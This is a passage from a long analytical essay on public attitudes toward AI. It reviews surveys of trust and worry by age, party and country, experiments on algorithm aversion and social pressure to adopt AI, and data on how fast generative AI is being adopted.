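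Some of this use isn't voluntary. Among employed adults in the Rutgers survey, 44% used AI for work and 31% said their job required it. If both shares refer to all employed adults, as they seem to, up to seven in ten of those who use AI at work may be required to. Workers may accept this without resentment, as they do having to use email, but rising use at work is weak evidence that they like the tools.

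The clearest sign of inertia in the polls comes from people who don't use AI. The Next Web (2026) reports from Pew's data that 60% of non-users put it down to lack of interest rather than lack of access or skill. Among American workers who have AI tools available but don't use them, 46% prefer to keep working as they do now, according to Gallup figures reported by the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah. About four in ten have ethical objections, worry about privacy or doubt that AI would help. This is the mild resistance that Mokyr described, in which people ignore a tool rather than boo it.

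### Whether people believe the answers

In 2026 Gallup and Microsoft surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries. Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026), a French summary of the results, reports that only 45% of American daily users trust AI's answers. NORC had found that 80% of Americans who used AI daily in their personal lives trusted its information, but that figure included people who trusted it only "some", while Gallup apparently counted only stronger trust. Both figures are accurate, and they describe people like the office manager at the plumbing firm, who relies on his chatbot and checks the prices.

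Questions about "trust" or "safety" in general are harder to interpret, because people's reasons for distrusting AI are not all about its answers. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), two-thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe. When asked why, people mentioned inaccurate information, but also criminals who might misuse AI and a lack of regulation.

Trust also depends on who would suffer from a mistake. The Rutgers survey covered decisions on jobs, loans, university places, parole and who gets medical treatment first. Fewer than one person in ten would let AI make the final decision unsupervised in any of these cases. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, would keep AI out entirely, although 34% would let it assist with hiring. A job applicant rejected by software can't check its reasoning the way a letter writer can check a draft, and may never know it was used.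 This is probably why 76% want employers to disclose its use.

Daily users of AI trust it more than other people do, but this doesn't seem to be because they understand it better. The Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. The average score was 48%, and random guessing would give about 50%. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, against 59% of everyone, but daily users scored only 49% on average. The researchers may have chosen statements that many people get wrong, so the scores don't prove that the public knows nothing about AI. They do suggest that daily use teaches people little about how it works.

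### Companies, governments and party loyalty

In Pew's February survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In both years, 59% lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. The February survey also found that 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, while only 3% expected it to become more secure.

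Republicans and Democrats have switched positions since 2024, which the totals don't show. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government on AI. By 2026, after Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. Rutgers found a similar switch in confidence that AI itself would act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the national figure stayed at about 46%.

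Supporters of both parties were exposed to the same chatbots in the same years, so the newness of AI can't explain why their confidence moved in opposite directions. Some of what people tell pollsters about AI is evidently a judgement on whoever is in power. But party loyalty can't account for all of the distrust, since most Republicans lacked confidence in a Republican government on AI.

The two parties are much more alike in what they want. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans supported strict regulation of AI. The research institute Stanford HAI reports that 41% of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, while 27% thought it would go too far. A majority also told Pew Research Center (2025) that they wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. People who distrust institutions or feel they have no choice would naturally want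 better rules and more control, which would do little for people who objected to AI simply because it is new.

People in other countries also differ over whom they trust. According to Stanford HAI, the median share of people across 25 countries who trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively was 53% in 2025, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The following year Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries, not all of which were in the 2025 figures. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, among other places, trusted China more than the United States.

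### Good for me, bad for the country

In a February Pew survey, 40% of Americans were pessimistic about AI's effects on society over the next 20 years, and 16% were optimistic. They were less negative about its effects on their own lives, with 31% pessimistic and 23% optimistic. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports the same gap abroad. In 25 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, most people who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, but in only 18 countries did most expect it to be good for their country.

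People can reasonably expect AI to harm society without expecting it to harm them. Suppose AI takes the jobs of one worker in ten and leaves the rest a little better off. All ten could reasonably call that bad for society, and nine would be right to expect no harm to themselves. Before its global survey, Gallup tested draft questions in long interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe a British participant who was not very worried personally but feared for jobs, "especially those early in their careers".

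The gap would also appear if AI were a collective trap, meaning that each user gains from it while everyone loses from its spread. The polls can't show that it is one, though, since people are often more pessimistic about their country than about their own lives. They know their own lives at first hand and learn about the country mostly from the news, which focuses on bad events.

Americans are also more often unsure how AI will affect them personally (19%) than how it will affect society (13%). Much of the worry in the polls is therefore a prediction about other people, which simple attachment to one's own habits does not easily explain.

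### Too fast

In February, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, while 19% thought the pace about right and 2% thought it too slow. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% said it was advancing too quickly, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from March, a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

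These answers fit the inertia explanation best, and they should be taken seriously. Very few people want AI to go faster, although about half the country uses it. But "too quickly" could mean faster than I can get used to, which is inertia; faster than Congress can pass laws, which is Ogburn's cultural lag; or faster than my daughter can find another career, which is Polanyi's concern about new work. Nobody seems to have asked people which they meant. People may also say much the same about change in general, and only older surveys can show whether they do.

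### A jump in 2023, and then the young

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned, from figures Pew published in August 2026.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
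| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

For the country as a whole, concern rose only once, between December 2022 and August 2023, in the first months after ChatGPT appeared. The wording can't explain the rise, since Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that the question was identical in both surveys. In 2022 Pew had dropped a short explanation of AI programs that introduced the question in 2021, but the result barely changed that year. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers a yearly survey of 32 countries, also describes a sudden shift between 2022 and 2023 and little change since.

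After 2023 the American total stayed between 50% and 52%. The margin of error in 2026 was 1.8 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Over the same three years the share of adults using ChatGPT more than doubled. If people disliked rapid change itself, their concern should have kept growing as the change continued, and if they only needed time to get used to AI, it should have faded. The national figure did neither because concern rose in some age groups and fell in others.

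The share of Americans aged 50 to 64 who were more concerned than excited about AI fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, as Gloria Caulfield might have predicted. Some of the fall comes from people in their late forties, who were less worried, moving into the age group. But after three years they make up only about a fifth of it, which would account for roughly two of the twelve points. Many people in the group therefore seem to have become less worried.

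Concern among adults under 30 went the other way, rising from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, even though most of them use chatbots. Pew Research Center also found that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years rose from 61% to 73% in the same period. Quinnipiac found that Generation Z, the youngest adults, was the most pessimistic generation about jobs.

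People aged 50 to 64 expect almost the same thing, with 72% foreseeing fewer jobs. But a 60-year-old will probably retire before most of those 20 years are over, while a 22-year-old has a whole career at stake. This fits an explanation based on threatened livelihoods much better than one based on novelty. The livelihoods explanation fits Americans aged 65 and over less well, since they are the least likely to expect job losses (63%) but the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI (59%). A general wariness of the new, or a fear of something the question on jobs doesn't cover, may well matter more to them.

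Concern about AI is also rising among young people outside the United States. АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of Pew's 37-country survey, says that older people are still more often concerned than younger ones, but that young people account for the recent rise in concern, most noticeably in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia.

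### The "Paradox of the Worried West"

In 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup and Microsoft surveyed, more people felt positive about AI than negative. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and the Palestinian territories. In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote up the results, said that the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta also ranked near the top for worry. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because these countries have plenty of AI users, and elsewhere people who use AI more tend to feel better about it.

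In Singapore, 46% of people use AI daily, the highest share in the study, and 77% of those who know about AI think it will help the country. In Canada, 29% use it daily and 64% of those who know about it are worried. In the United States, 74% are worried and only 36% expect AI mainly to help the country. Diego-Rosell suggested that people already living with stress may carry it over to AI, which seems likely in Egypt and the Palestinian territories. He added that Gallup's data can't separate a reaction to AI from a reaction to everything else.

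Pew's figures seem to contradict Gallup's, largely because the two asked different questions. In Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025), a median of 34% of adults across 25 countries were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. Gallup had first tried asking whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, but people in the test interviews resisted the choice. One woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup therefore asked a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling. The most common positive feeling was curiosity, and somebody can be curious about AI and still more concerned than excited. The different questions also explain why 74% of Americans count as worried in Gallup's survey and 52% as more concerned than excited in Pew's. As Roser points out, many people choose a middle answer when a pollster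 offers one, and 37% did so in Pew's latest American survey.

Gallup asked only people who had heard of AI how they felt about it. In a country where many haven't, those who answer are likely to be better educated and online more often than the rest. Pew found across 25 countries that people with less education and people who use the internet less were more often concerned about AI. Gallup's results may therefore make some poorer countries look more positive about AI than they would be if everyone had heard of it.

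Even so, the divide is probably real, because several pollsters using different methods find something like it. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, 39% of people in advanced economies trust AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging ones. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that Pew's 2026 survey found concern especially widespread in high-income countries. But about half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited in both of Pew's surveys, and rich countries such as Singapore and South Korea are among the less worried, so Diego-Rosell's description of worry as "a uniquely Western phenomenon" goes too far.

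South Korea also shows that worry about AI doesn't depend only on whether people expect it to destroy jobs. According to АПН, 76% of South Koreans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, as do 76% of Australians, the highest shares anywhere. South Koreans were also the most likely to expect a wider gap between rich and poor. Yet Australia had the highest share of people who were more concerned than excited, while in South Korea the excited outnumbered the concerned. South Koreans may see AI as an industry in which their country can win, or expect to find other work, but these surveys don't explain the difference.

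National averages can also make countries look more uniform than they are. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) used a 2024 survey of 29 countries and found that only 5% to 7% of the variation in people's attitudes was between countries. The rest was between people in the same country. With yes-or-no answers, even a large gap between countries produces a small percentage. If 61% of people were worried in half of the countries and 39% in the other half, the country would account for about 5% of the variation. Even so, nationality is a poor guide to whether a particular person is worried. Attitudes also depended on how AI was used. Americans were more worried than average about losing jobs and riding in driverless cars, and about average on surgery by robots.

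### Whether the same people use AI and worry about it

If 49% of a country use chatbots and 52% are more concerned than excited about AI, the two groups might hardly overlap, or every user could be among the concerned. National totals are consistent with both, so only surveys that report users' views separately can show which is true.

In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults, which implies about 51% among people who don't use it daily. Gallup found a slightly wider gap, with 68% of American daily users worried and 74% of Americans overall. In both surveys, many of the heaviest users were worried, so widespread use and widespread worry don't coexist just because some people use AI and others worry about it.

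If, as Gallup found, 68% of American daily users worry about AI and 55% don't trust its answers to the degree Gallup asked about, at least 23% must be in both groups, by the same arithmetic as for NORC's occasional users. The true figure is probably higher, since worried people are less likely to trust AI.

Other attitudes vary much more with use. Gallup asked Americans in 2025 whether AI was just another technological advance or a new kind of threat. Among daily users of chatbots and similar tools, 71% called it just another advance, compared with 35% of those who never used them. Civiqs found that the most frequent users, a small group, had highly positive opinions of AI. These findings are consistent with the worry among daily users because many people are both optimistic and worried. In the Melbourne survey, 68% of people were optimistic about AI and 61% were worried, so at least 29%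 were both.

People who use AI every day have already changed their habits, so attachment to old habits is unlikely to explain their worries about it. They could still dislike how fast everything else is changing, but they aren't natural examples of people who resist all change. Inertia is a much better explanation for why some people don't use AI than for why its users worry.

### Which comes first, use or trust

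In almost every survey, people who use AI more also trust it more. But as with NORC's hopeful daily users, the figures don't show which came first. "The biggest unanswered question is causality", Diego-Rosell told Gault. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the Rutgers researchers, said that use seems to increase people's confidence faster than their knowledge, but confident people may have taken up AI sooner.

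Comparing trust among users over time can mislead, because the figure can change even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 20 people in an office of 100 choose to use a chatbot and 16 of them, or 80%, trust its answers. The firm then makes 30 more people use it, of whom only six trust it. Trust among users falls to 22 in 50, or 44%, and a pollster might conclude that experience had disappointed people. If use had spread among enthusiasts instead, the pollster might conclude that experience had won them over. Since 31% of American workers say that their job requires AI, required use could already be lowering trust among users in some surveys.

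The age figures are some evidence against the simple idea that using AI makes people less worried about it. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), yet concern about AI has grown among the under-30s and fallen among people aged 50 to 64. But these figures are for whole age groups, and the young people who worry most could be those who use AI least.

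Income and type of job may also affect both use and trust. Ipsos found that 70% of higher-income workers said AI had saved them time in the past year, against 54% of those in low-income households. People in well-paid office jobs have more tasks that a chatbot can do, more freedom to decide when to use it and usually more savings if they lose their job. They might therefore use AI heavily and feel fairly calm about it without either causing the other.

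## Controlled experiments: aversion, social pressure and the threat of job loss

Experiments can test whether using AI makes people trust it, which surveys can't. If researchers randomly choose half of a group to get a chatbot, or to read that machines threaten their jobs, the two halves should otherwise be alike. Any later difference between them comes from the chatbot or the reading, or from chance.

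### Whether people dislike a machine's judgement

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), of the University of Pennsylvania, introduced the term "algorithm aversion" to psychology in *Algorithm Aversion*, which reports five studies. In the first, 361 people acted as a business school admissions officer and predicted how well past students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. At random, some people saw how accurate their own forecasts were, some saw the model's results, some saw both, and the rest skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would set their bonus for ten more students, at $1 for each close forecast.

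People would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model's forecasts and $1.38 by using their own. But those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, and in most of the studies this was true even when they had seen it outperform the human. In two of the studies, about airline passengers, the model made about half as much error as people did, yet seeing its results still made them less likely to choose it. Seeing a human's mistakes did not make people less likely to choose the human's forecasts.

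Other researchers often cite this as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, but Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that people who hadn't seen the model at work chose it more often than they chose a human. They expected a lot of it and gave up on it when it made mistakes. Inertia is a poor explanation, because if they had disliked the model for being new, they would have refused it from the start.

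Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. They suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whom the algorithm would replace. This comparison is tentative because it draws on two separate experiments, and participants stood to lose only a say over a bonus of at most $10. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its answers even slightly, as the office manager can when he corrects his chatbot's letters.

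Logg and her co-authors got the opposite result with a different design. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, showed them some advice (163 pounds, one pound off the truth) and let them guess again. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. Both were true, because the algorithm simply averaged other people's guesses. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

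weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds, was advised 163 and then guessed 152 moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.45. People gave advice that weight on average when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, but only 0.30 when the same advice was labelled as coming from other people. They also preferred the algorithm's advice when predicting which songs would be hits and whom a stranger would find attractive. Other researchers who were asked to forecast the result had expected the opposite.

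The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithms less weight than the public did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Mokyr would expect skilled workers in particular to resist a machine that does their job, but these professionals may simply be more confident in their own judgment.

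*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Jackson Lu of MIT and seven co-authors, combined 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. It measures preferences with Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers. If d is −0.5, about 69% of the ratings people give a human are above the average rating they give the AI. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for attention to them as individuals. Otherwise they preferred the human (d = −0.50). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of the first kind of task, and therapy and job interviews as examples of the second. A general resistance to new things would not depend so much on the task.

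Lu's team also found that people were more favourable towards AI in countries with low unemployment, which suggests that fear for livelihoods plays a part. They were less favourable in countries with high levels of education and internet use, where people have had the most time to get used to digital technology. That fits poorly with inertia as an explanation, but it agrees with the surveys in which richer countries are more pessimistic about AI. Because people were not randomly assigned to countries, these two findings are no stronger than survey evidence.

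*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) provides the best support for inertia in this literature. It pooled 440 results from two decades of experiments and found a mild average aversion to AI (d = −0.21), which had shrunk almost to nothing in the most recent years, especially for judgements of how competent AI is. People may have got used to AI, or they may have noticed that it became far more competent over the same years. The aversion was also smaller in more realistic studies, which suggests that some of it came from asking people to imagine situations they had never been in.

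These averages are rough. Lu's team found that people liked physical robots better than invisible algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found that they reacted worst to robots. In tourism the preference for humans has lasted. Peng, Sun and Feng (2026), in *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism*, pooled 46 experiments and found that people tended not to choose AI even when their opinions of it were neutral. Perhaps hotel guests are partly paying for human contact.

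### Products that people wish did not exist

Students who open TikTok every day evidently prefer having it to being the only ones without it. To find out whether students were also glad such apps existed, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, recruited more than 1,000 American college students in summer 2023. They asked some how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks, and asked others the same about Instagram.

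The researchers first asked each student what payment they would need to deactivate their account while everybody else stayed. They then asked the same question, but had students suppose that the other participating students at the university had also been offered money to leave. Finally, they asked about deactivating everyone's account at once, including the student's own, and let students name either a payment they would need or a sum they would give up to make it happen.

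| Average for active users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving when others are also asked to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone leaves together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share who would be better off without the app | 60% | 46% |

The researchers told students that one person at each university would be picked to receive a real offer, drawn by a computer. If that student had named a price below the offer, they would receive the full offer. It was therefore best to answer honestly, since naming too high a price could only lose a good deal. The researchers also said that the mass deactivation would go ahead if they recruited two-thirds of the students at the university. Students asked about Instagram thought this had roughly a 45% chance of happening.

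These answers fit the collective trap. The average user would pay $24 for a campus without TikTok, so if that campus is valued at zero, using TikTok along with everybody else is worth −$24. Leaving alone is worth $55 less, or −$79. The average user therefore does much better by staying than by leaving alone, but would be better off still if nobody had TikTok. Students who kept using an app they wished didn't exist most often gave fear of missing out as the reason.

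To test whether students wanted TikTok gone because they dislike technology companies or think people stare at their phones too much, the researchers asked 272 users of map apps the same questions. On average, these users wanted to keep the apps even if everyone else gave them up, so the students' wish to be rid of TikTok was not a general hostility to apps.

Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, which probably makes the trap look worse than it is. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who agreed. But the table leaves out students who didn't use the apps. Including them for TikTok raised the average sum that students would pay for a campus without it from $24 to $43, according to The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

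Three members of the team then tested the idea on AI with new co-authors. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for three months of a premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child. Parents gave an amount for each of four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the teenagers in their state used AI. The amount rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points, or about $11 (more than 60%) from the lowest case to the highest.

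All 993 parents in the main experiment read that AI helps with writing and language tasks. A randomly chosen half also read about a field experiment in which students who had used AI scored nearly 20% worse in quantitative reasoning once they no longer had it. These parents went from expecting AI to improve such skills to expecting it to harm them. They would still pay as much for the subscription as the other parents, but 57% of them wanted no students to use AI, compared with 44% of the others.

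Parents would pay for a product that many of them wanted banned, and the researchers ruled out some explanations other than social pressure. Telling parents that 80% of teenagers used AI, instead of 40%, did not make them think AI was any better. In a small follow-up with 200 parents, most said they would not let their child use AI if other children didn't. Among parents who wanted a ban but let their own child use AI, the most common reason was fear of the child falling behind, though only about a fifth mentioned it.

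Pressure may not be the whole explanation. A mother could believe that AI harms most students but that her own daughter uses it sensibly, and she too would buy the subscription and favour a ban. Parents also saw all four cases side by side, which may have prompted them to name a higher price for each. And half of the people who took the comprehension question got it wrong and could not continue. Still, the finding that parents pay more when other children use AI is evidence of pressure to adopt it, which an opinion poll could not provide. The finding applies best where people compete for places, as in schools and job applications. The office manager at the plumbing firm, by contrast, would save his hour whether or not other firms used chatbots.

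Social pressure can also discourage use. In the online experiment *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), 491 participants could spend their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had done a task with or without an AI model. On average, they destroyed 36% of the earnings of people who had relied entirely on the model. The people they punished did not threaten anyone's job, so the punishment looks more like anger at unearned pay than fear of job loss.

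Even people who want everyone to stop may not stop when told to. Australia has banned young teenagers from social media, but the Becker Friedman Institute reported in May 2026 that only about one in four 14- and 15-year-olds had complied. Bursztyn and his colleagues estimate that two-thirds would have to comply before young teenagers thought it worth doing so themselves, so a ban that most of them ignore leaves the trap in place.

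### Telling people about automation

In *No Rage Against the Machines*, Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, used three experiments to test whether the threat of automation would change people's political views. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), making people more aware of workplace automation did not reduce their opposition to globalization or increase their support for policies to prepare workers for automation. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people who blamed immigration and trade for lost jobs continued to do so even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater risk.

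Zhang's result counts against the idea that anyone who hears about job losses will turn against machines. But she measured support for particular policies. A warehouse worker might believe that robots will replace him and resent them, yet not support a retraining scheme because he expects nothing from it.

Workers do respond to the threat of job loss in some experiments. *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a column by economists reprinted on Naked Capitalism, reports that fear of automation leads workers to demand higher taxes and more redistribution. Workers also planned to join a union to protect their jobs, but did not plan to learn new skills or change occupation. Their plans to unionize resemble the framework knitters' collective action to protect their livelihoods. However, telling a researcher about a plan to join a union takes much less effort than joining one.

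Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed Americans and Germans and found that most saw digital technology as a major threat to employment overall, while a quarter worried about their own prospects. Giving randomly chosen participants reassuring scientific findings about automation's likely effect on jobs reduced these concerns. People worried less once they expected fewer job losses, so at least some of their worry was about jobs rather than the technology itself.

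The same information pushed people's views on policy in opposite directions, depending on what they had believed before. If, for example, support for a policy rose by six points in one half of a sample and fell by six in the other, the average wouldn't change, and a researcher who looked only at the average would report that the information had no effect. Some null results in this field may hide such a split.

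Another reason for small effects is that people have often heard the bad news already. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants knew little about AI and automation, but pessimism about jobs was widespread and many wanted the government to act. People with these views will learn little from a paragraph warning that AI may take jobs. The experiment also recorded whether participants signed real petitions on Change.org, which is closer to political action than ticking a box but takes little more effort.

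None of these experiments explains why most Americans say AI is advancing too quickly, but *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) offers a clue. On average, people in the study thought new technology at work was a good thing, and few wanted to slow it down. Both the survey answers and an experiment indicated that those who were worried about it did want to slow it down. There was little sign that they wanted compensation instead. This fits Polanyi's argument, since delay gives people time to find other work, whereas compensation depends on a government keeping its promises. But people who simply disliked change would ask for delay too, so the study doesn't show whether worried people wanted time to adjust or just disliked change.

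### Giving people AI to use

If distrust came mainly from unfamiliarity, a session with a chatbot should reduce it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) tested this in *Rage Against the Machine?*, an online experiment with 1,041 British adults of working age, some of whom used generative AI. Using it improved people's opinion of the technology and made them no more afraid for their own jobs, which is what we would expect from inertia. The result also suggests that the link between use and trust in the surveys exists partly because use increases trust.

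But the people who had used AI also became more supportive of progressive social policy. Political scientists usually expect people to want more social protection when they feel at risk themselves, but these people did not feel at risk. The researchers think they may have been concerned for others. A person who has just watched a chatbot write a decent report in seconds might like it, feel safe in her own job and worry about a colleague. If so, using AI can improve people's view of it without making them more hopeful about society. Polls find this combination of views among many daily users.

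The experiment ran in the middle of 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and few employers had built AI into their work. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* says that people may come to feel more at risk as companies use AI more widely and it becomes clearer who wins and who loses. Someone who tries a chatbot for half an hour at a researcher's request is also under no pressure to adopt it, and might form a different opinion from a clerk whose manager has just replaced half the department with it.

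Rojas (2025) studied students over a university course, which gave them longer to get used to AI. One section had structured access to AI, with limits on how students could use it, and the other had none. Students with access were more inclined to keep using AI and to choose careers that rely on it, and they rated the course more highly, but their exam scores were no better. People can evidently come to like a tool without doing better because of it. Comparing whole sections is weaker evidence than randomly assigning individual students, though, because any other difference between the sections could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

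### What a short experiment leaves out

The people in these studies bet a few dollars or gave up an app for a month at most, and none of them lost a trade. Experimenters can tell a randomly chosen group that its jobs are at risk, but they can't ethically put those jobs at risk, and reading about unemployment is a poor substitute for experiencing it. If threats to livelihoods are the main source of anger, these experiments will tend to underestimate it. They are much better at detecting the pressure to adopt, because a parent's worry about falling behind exists before the experiment starts.

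Comparing randomly assigned groups also cancels out anything that affects everyone equally. If, over five years, news of layoffs lowers everyone's opinion of AI by ten points while using a chatbot raises each user's opinion by three, an experiment that randomly gives some people chatbots would find a gain of three, because users and non-users have read the same news. A poll that follows the users over those five years would find a loss of seven, which is also correct. From the experiment alone, one would expect the public to grow fond of AI as more people use it, even though users' opinion fell.

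Experiments can also miss effects on protest, because they mostly measure averages and few people protest. Suppose that half of 2,000 participants read that AI threatens their work, and that this doubles the share prepared to join a protest, from 1% to 2%. That is 20 people against 10, a difference that is usually not statistically significant, so the researcher would probably report no effect. In a town of 50,000 adults, the same increase would mean 500 more people prepared to protest at a council meeting about a data centre.

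Timing may matter most. If someone had lent spinning jennies to a random sample of Lancashire weavers' families in 1785, the families would probably have liked them, since the jenny brought in money and ended the shortage of weft. The finding would have been sound, but it would not have predicted the riots against power looms in 1826. To study a change that takes a generation, researchers need to follow whole workplaces or towns for years, and these must have received the technology at different times for reasons unrelated to their politics. Caprettini and Voth were able to use something like this variation because of the clay soils of southern England.

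## Observed behaviour: adoption, compulsion and protest

Nobody has yet studied how whole towns respond to AI over a generation, but there are already records of people opening chatbots, buying subscriptions, going on strike and voting. These records don't depend on people's memory or their wish to sound sensible to a pollster, but they seldom show why people acted.

### How many people use AI

Microsoft estimates how many people use generative AI from data on which programs run on many of the world's computers, rather than from surveys, and adjusts for people who use other companies' devices. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 16.3% of people worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1% in the first half. The figure for working-age Americans is 28.3%.

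Surveys find nearly twice as many American users as Microsoft does. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports a 2025 survey in which 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, ten percentage points more than a year earlier. The true figure could lie in between, because Microsoft may miss some use on phones and some people may tell a survey that they use AI when they have tried it once. Growth has continued since then, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts self-reported use in the United States at 62% in May 2026. Nearly 90% of those users open the tools every week, and about a quarter open them daily.

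Use at work is harder to measure. The Stanford lab notes that surveys disagree even about its direction, with one finding a fall and two others a rise towards half of workers. Official figures for firms are hard to compare over time because the survey question changed. The Census Bureau has asked American businesses about AI since September 2023, but at first only about AI used in "producing goods or services". In November 2025, as the Federal Reserve (2026) explains, it began asking about AI in any business function, so a bakery that used a chatbot only for its newsletter might have answered no in October and yes in December.

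AI use at work is also widespread but often limited to a minority of workers. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. More than 40% of individual tasks have at least a fifth of the people who do them using AI, but fewer than 3% have at least half.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that generative AI spread through the American population faster than the personal computer or the internet, and through workplaces about as fast as the personal computer. The comparison starts from each technology's first mass-market product. VentureBeat, reporting an early version of the results, noted that computers took three years to reach 20% of people, while generative AI reached nearly 40% in two.

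The researchers think AI spread faster than early computers because of home use, since AI is cheaper and more portable. IBM's first personal computer cost over $1,500 in 1981, while people can try a chatbot for free on a phone they already own. Fast adoption is therefore weaker evidence of enthusiasm for AI than it would have been for computers. At work, where the employer usually pays and old systems and habits get in the way, AI has not spread faster than computers did. That fits the mild inertia Mokyr described.

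### Rich countries and poor ones

Microsoft ranks the United Arab Emirates first, with 64.0% of working-age people using AI, and Singapore second with 60.9%. Norway, Ireland, France and Spain come next. The United States ranks 24th, although it builds most of the leading models. In the richer countries that Microsoft groups as the Global North, 24.7% of working-age people use AI, compared with 14.1% in the Global South, and the gap widened by 0.8 percentage points in six months.

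AI use is high in both Ireland and Singapore, but Irish people were among the most worried in Gallup's survey and Singaporeans among the least.

South Korea's recent rise in AI use is a good example of why people take it up. In the second half of 2025, the country moved from 25th to 18th in the world, and the share of people using AI grew from about 26% to more than 30%. Microsoft gives three reasons. The government promoted AI, a fashion for cartoon-style pictures made with ChatGPT brought in people who had never tried it, and the models became much better at Korean. On a test taken from South Korea's university entrance exam, one OpenAI model scored 16 and a later one scored 100. People spend less time correcting a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, so it becomes worth using for more tasks. The rise could have happened without any change in Koreans' attitude to new things.

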